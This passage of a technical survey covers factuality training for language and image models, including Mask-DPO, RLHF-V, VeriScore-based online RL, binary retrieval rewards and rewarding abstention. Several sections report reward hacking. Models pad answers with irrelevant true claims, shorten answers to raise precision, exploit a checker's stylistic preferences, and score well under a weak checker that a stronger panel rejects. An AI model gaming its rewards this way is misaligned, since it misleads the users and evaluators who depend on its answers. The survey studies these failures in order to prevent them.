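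However, the two reward models differed in training data as well as caution. Both scored answers from Llama-2-7B during PPO, but only the conservative one had trained on answers of that kind, so part of its advantage may come from familiarity with the text. Lowering the standard reward model's scores on unfamiliar subjects, without retraining it, could test this. As with FactTune, FActScore supplied both the training scores and the final results.

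### Testing the rule on other models

From the biography experiment, Lin and colleagues concluded that training data should be built from the model's own answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared such answers with Wikipedia text as SFT data for three 7-billion-parameter models, on biographies, plots and medical terms. Each training answer had the same number of claims whatever its source, which removed a length difference that could have affected the comparison.

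Training on randomly selected claims from the model's own answers gave better results than training on Wikipedia text in six of the nine combinations of model and subject. Keeping only the claims that Wikipedia supported raised that to all nine. The best filter was a probe that predicted from the model's internal activity whether a claim was true, without consulting Wikipedia when choosing claims, though in one case it led by only 0.1 points. With Mistral-7B and biographies, accuracy was 54.9% after training on Wikipedia text, 53.4% with random claims from the model's own answers, 69.5% with the Wikipedia filter and 76.6% with the probe.

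A newer and smaller model gave less support to the rule. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, repeated FLAME's SFT step on Qwen3-4B with prompts from Open Assistant, the dataset used in the original. They compared it with several ways of removing claims from the training answers, then tested each model on biographies of 500 people:

| Answers used for SFT | Supported share | Supported claims, all biographies | Refusals |
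|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| Model's own for factual prompts (FLAME) | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| Model's own, unsupported claims removed | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Human, claims the model finds improbable removed | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Human, claims the model cannot recall removed | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the model's own answers, as in FLAME, did no better than SFT on human answers. A small pre-trained model makes many mistakes, and SFT on its unfiltered answers teaches it to repeat them. Once Becker and colleagues had removed the claims that the model did not seem to know from the human answers, those answers worked better than the model's own, filtered or unfiltered. Whether the model knows the claims in an answer therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it.

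To test whether the model could recall a claim, they wrote five questions about it and sampled two replies to each. They kept the claim if at least two questions led to a reply that supported it and no more than two led to one that contradicted it. If too little remained, they replaced the training answer with a refusal. The resulting model made about 2,000 unsupported claims, compared with 9,000 after training on the full human answers, but it also refused half the biographies and made half as many supported claims. Removing only improbable claims cut unsupported claims to about 6,100 with almost no loss of supported ones.

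Filtering every training answer may not be necessary. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known facts late in training also reduces hallucination.

These tests all concern SFT, which cannot mark a false claim in the model's own answer as wrong. The results for Qwen3-4B are therefore evidence against FLAME's SFT step on a small model, but not against its factuality pairs. They also don't show whether retrieval pairs would damage a newer model as much as they damaged Llama-2-7B.

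## Marking the false part instead of the whole answer: Mask-DPO and RLHF-V

FactTune and FLAME check an answer claim by claim, but then combine the verdicts into one score and train on the whole answer. Suppose a ten-sentence biography of Marie Curie is accurate except for one sentence, which gives her birthplace as Kraków instead of Warsaw. If this is the rejected answer, DPO makes the nine true sentences less likely along with the false one. If it is the chosen answer, DPO makes the false sentence more likely along with the other nine.

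This happens because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its sentences. For an answer with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the term in the DPO loss is

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

and every sentence enters the sum with the same sign. Over many pairs the side effects partly cancel, since true sentences appear in chosen answers as well as rejected ones, but they still add noise to the training.

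### Which sentences count in Mask-DPO

Mask-DPO, which Gu and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, leaves the misleading sentences out of the loss:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each question.
2. ANAH-v2, the sentence checker from the FactTune rerun, labels each sentence "no facts", "no hallucination", "contradictory" or "unverifiable". Sentences with either of the last two labels count as hallucinated, and all others count as correct.
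3. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the rejected one.
4. Training uses only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the hallucinated sentences of the rejected answer.

With $a_i = 0$ for a correct sentence and $a_i = 1$ for a hallucinated one, the two masked sums are

$$M_w = \sum_{i:\,a_i=0} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})} \qquad\qquad M_l = \sum_{j:\,a_j=1} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}$$

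where $M_w$ runs over the chosen answer and $M_l$ over the rejected one. The loss is $-\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)]$. The direct effect on each kind of sentence is:

| Sentence | Ordinary DPO | Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the chosen answer | More likely | More likely |
| Hallucinated, in the chosen answer | More likely | Ignored |
| Correct, in the rejected answer | Less likely | Ignored |
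| Hallucinated, in the rejected answer | Less likely | Less likely |

An ignored sentence can still change in probability, because the model uses the same parameters for every sentence. It also remains in the context, so the model may learn to follow a false sentence with a true one.

The rule counts sentences without facts, such as "I hope this helps", as correct. Training therefore makes them more likely when they appear in chosen answers but never makes them less likely when they appear in rejected ones. In ordinary DPO, the increase from chosen answers and the decrease from rejected ones would tend to offset each other.

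### Results against ordinary DPO

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. Ordinary DPO and Mask-DPO used pairs labelled by the same checker, so the comparison isolates the mask:

| Training | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
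| Ordinary DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

As measured by ANAH-v2, Mask-DPO's answers had about a fifth fewer errors than ordinary DPO's and about 100 more correct sentences. But ANAH-v2 also labelled the training data, and its count of correct sentences includes those without facts. The difference was much smaller when measured with FActScore. Mask-DPO's answers averaged 5.9 correct claims and 18.6 errors, compared with 5.7 and 19.0 for ordinary DPO.

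On 183 biographies, which resembled none of the training questions, Mask-DPO raised the FActScore from 30.3% to 39.4%. Errors per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so the biographies contained 43% fewer claims overall. FactTune reached 38.0% in the same test while keeping more correct claims. FactTune's training pairs came from a different scorer, so the differences between the two methods' results could come from the mask, the labels or both.

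Mask-DPO had mixed effects on other abilities. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH fell from 52.7% to 47.7%, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 26.8% to 31.8%. Two programming scores fell by one to two points.

Gu and colleagues also tried giving the model a reference document when it wrote the chosen answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. This backfired, as FLAME's similar experiment with retrieval pairs had. The share of correct sentences fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's 49.2%, and incorrect sentences nearly tripled to 1,347. Errors in the chosen answers are an unlikely cause, because the mask removes the sentences detected as hallucinated. The explanations discussed for FLAME, unfamiliar facts and a difference in style, remain possible.

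### More topics or more questions

The full training set had three questions on each of 2,682 topics. The advantage of covering more topics, mentioned in the section on FactTune, narrowed when Gu and colleagues used two thirds of the questions instead of one third:

| Share of the questions used | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 65.0% | 69.0% |
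| Two thirds | 71.6% | 73.0% |
| All | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Gu and colleagues suggest that a model confuses facts about topics it represents similarly, and that training on one topic helps separate it from its neighbours. To test this, they split the training topics in half by distance from the test topics in Llama's own internal representation. Training on the nearer half gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the farther half. When they measured distance with other models, the gap was less than one point, about the same as between two random halves.

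Mask-DPO also argues that the training changed the model's knowledge, not just which answers it tends to give. When ANAH-v2 picked the answer with the largest share of correct sentences from 256 attempts at each question, the trained model scored 94.1% and the original model 81.0%, whereas in earlier work on mathematics extra attempts had closed the gap between trained and untrained models. But this way of picking favours answers that say little, so the result is weak evidence of new knowledge.

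### Correcting image descriptions by hand

Annotators can also mark errors smaller than a sentence. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to correct the unsupported parts of a model's answers about images. If a model describes "a red bus beside two cyclists" and the photograph shows only one cyclist, the annotator changes "two cyclists" to "one cyclist" and leaves the rest alone. Training then uses the corrected answer as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

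The answers came from Muffin, the model that Yu and colleagues then trained. They collected about 1,400 corrected answers, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%. Most of the others concerned actions or attributes such as colour.

Their variant of DPO gives the corrected segments extra weight. It replaces the log-probability of an answer with

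$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i \in y_u} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma \sum_{y_i \in y_c} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|$$

where $y_u$ contains the unchanged tokens and $y_c$ the corrected ones. For the rejected answer, $y_c$ contains the original, wrong tokens. Yu and colleagues set $\gamma = 5$. In an 80-token answer with 10 corrected tokens, those 10 then carry 50 of the 120 units of weight, or 42%, instead of 12.5%. Dividing by $N$ prevents longer answers from getting higher scores.

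Even without this weighting, the pairs focus training on the errors. Both answers are identical up to the first correction, so that part cancels exactly in ordinary DPO. Matching words after the correction cancel only approximately, because the text before them differs.

### How far unsupported claims fell

Yu and colleagues had people check 146 answers for errors of any kind, and they measured errors about objects separately on Object HalBench, a test of detailed image descriptions:

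| Model | Answers with any error | Answers with an object error | Object HalBench: descriptions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, before training | 74.7% | 33.6% | 50.5% |
| Muffin, fine-tuned on VQAv2 only | 65.1% | 34.3% | – |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 57.5% | 21.9% | – |
| RLHF-V | 55.5% | 21.9% | 12.2% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 72.6% | 37.7% | 38.1% |

The 34.8% reduction in hallucination that the abstract reports is the relative fall in object errors, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any error fell less, by 26% in relative terms, and more than half of the answers still contained one.

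Human corrections account for only part of RLHF-V's improvement. The method also includes supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions and answers about images. This fine-tuning alone produced half of the reduction in answers with any error. It did not reduce object errors, so that improvement came from the corrections. Giving extra weight to corrected segments made little difference, since the gap between 57.5% and 55.5% is only three answers out of 146.

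GPT-4's rating of how informative the model's answers were rose from 33.4 to 40.0. On another benchmark, LLaVA-Bench, the model's conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its scores fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning.

### Corrections compared with rankings

LLaVA-RLHF, in the last row of the table, learned from comparisons of whole answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues paid $3,000 for 10,000 of these comparisons (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 2023). Raters had to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations and consider helpfulness only when neither answer had any. InstructGPT's labellers had instead put helpfulness first when they ranked training answers.

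Standard RLHF did not reduce hallucination. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's general quality score from 86.3 to 93.4, but left its score on the hallucination test MMHal-Bench at 1.8. Sun and colleagues found that the model had learned to get higher rewards by giving longer answers. They then gave the reward model human-written captions of each image, and added penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1, though they warn that short or evasive answers can also score well on this test.

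Sun and colleagues also tried using their reward model only to remove poor examples from the supervised training data, but hallucination scores barely changed. They suggest that the model needed negative feedback to recognise its own errors, or that the reward model was too weak to filter the data well.

RLHF-V and LLaVA-RLHF started from different models, so the table does not compare corrections with rankings directly. For a closer comparison, Yu and colleagues trained their own model on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. Training on about 200 corrections gave a similar hallucination rate. Yu and colleagues attribute the corrections' efficiency to clearer labels and feedback aimed at the errors.

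Another possible reason is that the corrected answers came from Muffin, the model being trained, whereas LLaVA-RLHF's came from a different model and were therefore not on-policy. When Yu and colleagues used their corrections to train LLaVA, which had not written the original answers, its hallucination rate fell by only 5.9% in relative terms.

### Negatives made on purpose

Later image work often replaces human annotators with programs that provoke errors. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, used existing high-quality descriptions as chosen answers, most of them from a dataset built with GPT-4V. They made about 22,000 pairs with three kinds of negative:

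- **Visual distraction.** The model describes an image using only the 500 pieces of it that receive the least attention, so it misses the most relevant parts.
- **Long descriptions.** A program removes the last two sentences of a good description and has the model continue it repeatedly, because errors become more common as descriptions get longer.
- **Conflicting text.** GPT-4o-mini rewrites details of a description so that they contradict the image. The model sees this false text before the question, and its misled answer becomes the negative example.

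With LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the share of descriptions mentioning an object not in the image fell from 51.2% to 16.6% on the CHAIR test. On a second benchmark, AMBER, the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 35.1% to 15.8%. The share of the image's objects that the model mentioned there fell only from 51.8% to 50.2%, so the model did not improve simply by describing much less.

Training only on conflicting-text pairs left the CHAIR rate at 51.2%. Adding the long descriptions reduced it to 28.4%, and adding visual distraction reduced it to 16.6%. Each step also added thousands of pairs, so some of the gain may come from more data. The long-description pairs resemble human corrections in one respect, since the two answers in each pair start with the same text and differ only towards the end.

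Constructed negatives also helped less in an experiment on models that reason before answering. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained such models on shortened versions of their own reasoning. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL, then corrected the reasoning sentence by sentence, given the image and the right answer. In each pair, the corrected reasoning was the chosen side, and the rejected side was the original reasoning, reasoning about a partly masked image, or reasoning that followed an instruction to rely on general knowledge over the image.

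On five models, the share of captions with an object error fell by 1.7 to 5.4 points. The largest fall was in Orsta-R1, from 40.7% to 35.3%. Without the constructed negatives (masked images and misleading instructions), its rate still fell to 37.0%, so most of its improvement came from the other parts of the method, including the corrections. The constructed negatives accounted for about five captions out of 300.

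A human correction identifies an error the model made on its own and supplies the right wording. A constructed negative is cheaper, but its errors may not be typical of the model, and it may contain no error. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their negatives further, so a continuation that happened to describe the image correctly would still count as a negative example.

### Cost and mistakes of fine labels

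Correcting an answer takes more work than choosing between two, because the annotator has to find every error and write a replacement. At Sun and colleagues' price of 30 cents per comparison, 2,200 comparisons cost $660. If 200 corrections work as well, they are cheaper as long as each costs less than $3.30, which is eleven times the price of a comparison.

Automated labels avoid this expense but require a lot of computation. Mask-DPO uses 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, about 257,000 in total, and ANAH-v2 checks every sentence in them.

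The checker's mistakes can undo much of the benefit of the mask. The rejected biography of Marie Curie has nine true sentences and one false one. If the checker labels each sentence correctly 90% of the time, then on average it wrongly marks 0.9 true sentences as hallucinated and correctly marks 0.9 false ones, so half of the sentences that training penalizes are true. If it is right only 70% of the time, about 80% of them are true. Ordinary DPO is still worse in this respect, since nine of the ten sentences it penalizes are true. But if the checker labels the false sentence as true, Mask-DPO ignores it, while ordinary DPO would have made it less likely.

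Labeling whole sentences is also too coarse for some errors. "Marie Curie, who was born in Kraków, won two Nobel Prizes" contains a false claim and a true one, and Mask-DPO treats them alike. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but say suitable automated checkers are lacking.

Automated checks of image descriptions face a similar problem when the checker cannot see the image. GPT-4 graded answers to MMHal-Bench questions using a list of objects in the image and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues found GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time about whether two models' answers contained hallucinations. Yu and colleagues found its grading unreliable because the written information about the images was incomplete, so they had people judge hallucinations instead.

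### Beyond objects

Errors about which objects are in an image are the easiest to count, because a program can compare the objects in a description with a list for the image. This test misses a cup in the wrong place or a coat of the wrong colour. In RLHF-V's human evaluation, which covered some of these errors, the share of answers with a mistake about position fell from 16.4% to 7.5%, and the share with a mistake about number fell from 26.0% to 14.4%. Fine-tuning on VQAv2 alone had already reduced the share with number mistakes to 17.1%, so the corrections mattered more for position.

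AMBER also includes yes-or-no questions about whether objects exist, what they look like and how they relate to one another. Fu and colleagues' method raised the score on these questions from 74.5 to 84.1, although its training data contained only descriptions. Fang and colleagues report much smaller gains of 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points in accuracy. Both papers combine the question types in these results, so better object recognition could account for part of the improvement.

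In another test, a GPT-4 model compared each sentence of a description with detailed human notes on the image, including attributes and relations. Fang and colleagues' method reduced Orsta-R1's share of hallucinated sentences by 14%, and its descriptions became longer. Earlier training methods did not always help these reasoning models. After training with RLAIF-V, which learns from AI feedback, R1-Onevision's rate of captions with object errors rose from 36.7% to 39.0%, and its accuracy on the AMBER questions fell from 81.5% to 81.0%.

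## Fact-checking long answers during reinforcement learning

FactTune, FLAME and Mask-DPO all prepared their preference pairs before DPO began, but a fixed set of pairs goes out of date as the model learns. Suppose a model tends to invent birth dates. Once training has corrected this, pairs about birth dates are of little further use, and if the model has meanwhile started to invent job titles, no pair marks that error as wrong. In online reinforcement learning, a program checks the current model's new answers throughout training, so the negative examples change along with the model's errors. However, the checker has to keep up with training, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers that exploit a flaw in the scoring.

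### How models exploit a precision reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a team at Meta applied online training to long answers. They checked the answers with VeriScore, which extracts the verifiable claims from an answer and searches the web for evidence on each one. Its precision score is the share of claims that the evidence supports, as in FActScore.

A model can raise its precision by stating fewer facts. Developers can prevent this by also rewarding the number of correct facts, but the model can then earn more reward by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

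The team therefore combined three scores. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu R_{\mathrm{rel}}$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the second rewards detail. The relevance score $R_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

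### DPO and online training compared

The team first used SFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering. For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each prompt and paired the two with the largest gap in precision, provided their lengths differed by no more than 10%. For online training, the model wrote four new answers to each of about 4,000 prompts. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks. Helpfulness is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

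| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
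| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model made about half as many unsupported claims as the original and 23% more supported ones. The team trained it without a separate reward for detail ($\lambda = 0$). Even so, every GRPO run produced at least as many supported claims as the original model. One reason may be that $F/(T+1)$ slightly favours longer answers. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with fifty scores 0.98.

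DPO reached almost the same precision as the main model, but it scored 17 points lower on helpfulness. Most of that gap comes from the reward, since about 11 points came with the relevance reward and 6 with the switch to online training. The team chose the DPO pairs by precision alone, and GRPO with a precision-only reward also scored below 50% on helpfulness.

Rewarding detail without relevance gave the highest precision and the lowest helpfulness, because the model added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. All of these measurements come from automated judges. The team tested with different models from those used in training, but did not have people check the answers.

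### A reward of one bit

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the graded score with a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). For each answer, a search program retrieves eight relevant passages from stored web pages. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then compares the whole answer with the passages, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise.

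A graded score can rise when a model adds safe statements to an answer without fixing its errors. Under the binary reward, the padded answer still gets 0. Once an answer contains no contradictions, further padding or changes of style do not increase the reward, and the penalty for diverging from the reference model discourages unnecessary changes.

Failed searches also do less harm. If the passages are unrelated to the topic, they contradict nothing, so every answer in the group gets a score of 1 and all the advantages are zero. A score based on support would in that case count true claims as errors.

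The table compares the rewards for an answer with ten claims, two of them false, and for three rewrites of it. In this hypothetical example, $\mu = 0.1$ and the relevance judge prefers the original answer and the eight-claim version to the reference answer, but not the other two rewrites.

| Answer | Plain precision, $F/T$ | Meta, precision and relevance | Meta, all three (λ = 0.1) | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
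| 8 true claims, 2 false | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Cut to 3 true claims | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Only the 2 false claims removed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 10 true but irrelevant claims added | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0 |

Meta's reward correctly ranks the eight-claim version first and penalizes the cut to three claims. But padding also raises the score, because ten extra true claims add more than the lost relevance point subtracts. The binary reward doesn't increase with padding, but it gives the eight-claim and three-claim versions the same score.

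Short answers are also more likely to earn the binary reward. If each claim is correct 90% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-claim answer earns the reward 35% of the time and a three-claim answer 73%. Chen and colleagues' model did give brief, uninformative answers when they set the penalty for diverging from the reference model to $\beta = 0.001$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this.

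### Errors and other skills after binary training

Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on prompts from real conversations. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Incorrect claims, biographies | Incorrect claims, WildHallucination | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most factual answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
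| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Online, general quality score | 80.4% | 50.3% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Online, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Online, binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had removed mostly false claims. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the binary reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in biographies from 81.9% to 46.5%, while VeriScore reduced it to 61.1%. The binary reward also applies to short questions, where "I don't know" earns 1 because it contradicts nothing (the next section covers such rewards).

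The models mostly kept their other skills. Qwen3-8B's scores on mathematics and programming rose slightly, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 87.2 to 85.2. Qwen3-4B's average over the ten tests fell by half a point.

The binary reward beats VeriScore most clearly on AlpacaEval, which measures the quality of open-ended answers. But Chen and colleagues describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, and Meta found that helpfulness also falls without one. Chen and colleagues planned to stop training if any skill score fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so either the rule did not apply to that run or most of the drop came between two checks.

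Answer quality still fell when Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5. When they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model made accurate but less relevant statements. Having the binary reward's checker rate answers from 0 to 10 let the model exploit the checker's preference for certain styles. They conclude that the binary reward works because it scores the whole answer and gives no partial credit.

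### What an error-free answer leaves out

GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer fails, and an all-or-nothing reward makes such groups more common. If a model has a 5% chance of writing a fully correct answer, all the answers in a group of eight fail 66% of the time. *SEVA* (2026) reports a related problem in training a fact-checking agent: typically, five to seven of eight responses got no reward.

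Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how such a reward affects the content of answers in *From Refuse to Richness*. Their strictest reward was 1 only if every factual sentence had support. They also wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question to measure whether an answer covered what it should.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims |
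|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Rewarding support alone doubled the share of fully supported answers on both models but made the answers less complete. The DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly in early runs that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that correct claims held steady. The difference may be because, under Wang and colleagues' reward, an answer also fails if it contains a claim that the evidence doesn't mention, so every extra claim is riskier.

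The combined reward is $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R_{\mathrm{rel}}$, where $G$ is 1 for a fully supported answer, $C$ is the checklist score, and $R_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is 1 if the answer wins the relevance comparison and 0 if it loses. Covering all the required points gives $C = 0.8$, and optional points count only after that. An answer that covers all five required points and wins the relevance comparison, but contains one false sentence, gets 0.42. A fully supported answer that covers only one of the five and loses the comparison gets 0.56. Correcting the false sentence in the first answer raises its reward to 0.92, so the model gains most by being both accurate and complete.

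On creative-writing prompts, which were unlike the training data, the support-only reward cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the combined reward raised it to 29.2%.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) uses a minimum number of claims instead of a checklist. Half of its reward shrinks with each wrong claim, and the other half depends on the answer having at least as many claims as the original model's. This penalizes cutting the answer from ten claims to three, but it also penalizes removing only the two false claims unless the model adds two others.

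### An independent reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained models again with five methods, including FLAME and Meta's, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* With Meta's original setup, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. But they used a tenth of the published training and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so this is weak evidence against the full method.

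They then used all five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models in the same way. Apart from one method that gave very short answers, only Meta's method significantly improved on the original model. After they filtered out irrelevant claims, its combined score for precision and recall on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the original model. The three online methods did no better as a group than the two offline ones.

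The reproduction also supports the concern about padding. About 36% of the biographies from the Meta-style model contained true but irrelevant claims, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. However, this does not show that training caused the padding. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 points for the trained model and 7 for the untrained one. On general factual questions, precision fell by 15 points for the trained model and 13 for the untrained one.

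### Rewarding single steps

Standard GRPO penalizes a failed answer's correct steps along with its mistakes. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) adjusted the advantage for each reasoning step. They had found that in nearly 70% of the faulty reasoning they examined, the model got a fact wrong but answered correctly when asked for the same fact separately.

The method compares each step with the other attempts at the same problem. The model being trained labels each of those attempts as supporting the step, contradicting it or doing neither, and attempts with a correct final answer count four times as much as the rest. Inconsistent steps then take more of the penalty when an attempt fails, and consistent steps get more of the credit when it succeeds. The adjustment changes a step's weight by at most 20%.

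The gains over ordinary GRPO were small. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 55.3% on TruthfulQA and from 17.8% to 19.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The tests covered mathematics and short questions, not long factual answers. Like FactTune's confidence scores, the method can also miss a false step that appears in every attempt, because the step looks consistent.

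*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) cuts an attempt off at its first unfaithful step and has the model continue again from there. If the original attempt earns 0 and the new one earns 1, the shared beginning gets the average reward of 0.5, the original ending gets 0.5 less than that, and the new ending gets 0.5 more. Like the corrected image descriptions in RLHF-V, the two versions differ only after the error, so training can target the error without scoring every step separately.

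### Checker errors and missing evidence

Two of the researchers who carried out the reproduction also checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. In training, each mistaken rejection would penalize the model for a claim that had support.

If one rejected claim makes the reward 0, checker errors favour short answers even when the model makes no mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims. An entirely true answer with three claims then passes 86% of the time, and one with ten passes only 60% of the time. With a precision reward, entirely true answers score 0.95 on average whatever their length.

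A better checker reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with two checkers, one that agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time and one that agreed 92%. With the weaker checker, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less. The model trained with the better checker still earned credit for some answers the panel rejected.

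When a fact-checking method finds no evidence about a claim, it may penalize a true claim or miss a false one. VeriScore gives unsupported claims the same label as false ones. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points, a larger change than any training method produced. Binary RAR has the opposite weakness, because it gives full reward to an invented detail that no retrieved passage mentions. To limit this, Chen and colleagues discarded prompts with fewer than three documents. Their final tests required support for each claim and still found far fewer errors, so the model had not mainly learned to invent details that the retrieved passages didn't cover.

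*FARCA* (2026) scores each claim from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported), with 0 when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. It also measures how reliable each verdict is by estimating how much the verdict depends on the key sentences in the evidence.

### The cost of checking

The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer. Meta's experiment had 16,000 answers, four for each of 4,000 prompts, so checking them one after another would have taken about 22 days. The team ran the extraction, search and verification steps in parallel, which reduced the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total. The checker needed 32 H100 GPUs, as many as the training itself. Human checking would have cost $64,000 at the $4 per answer that the team cites.

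Chen and colleagues made checking two to four times as fast as with VeriScore by downloading the web pages before training and checking each answer in a single pass, without splitting it into claims. However, they found the pages by searching with an existing answer to each prompt, so the stored evidence may not cover claims the model adds about topics missing from that answer.

Hu and colleagues' method needs no search, but comparing the attempts made training about 40% slower than ordinary GRPO. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also avoids outside evidence, taking its reward from probes of the model's internal activity.

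## Rewarding "I don't know" above a wrong answer

A model that has not learned someone's birth year can guess or say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most training and most benchmarks favour guessing, because they score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a model that gives each of ten birth years a 10% probability will average 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know".

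Their remedy is to penalize errors and to tell the model how large the penalty is. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model that is right with probability $p$ then earns $p - L(1-p)$ on average by answering, which is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

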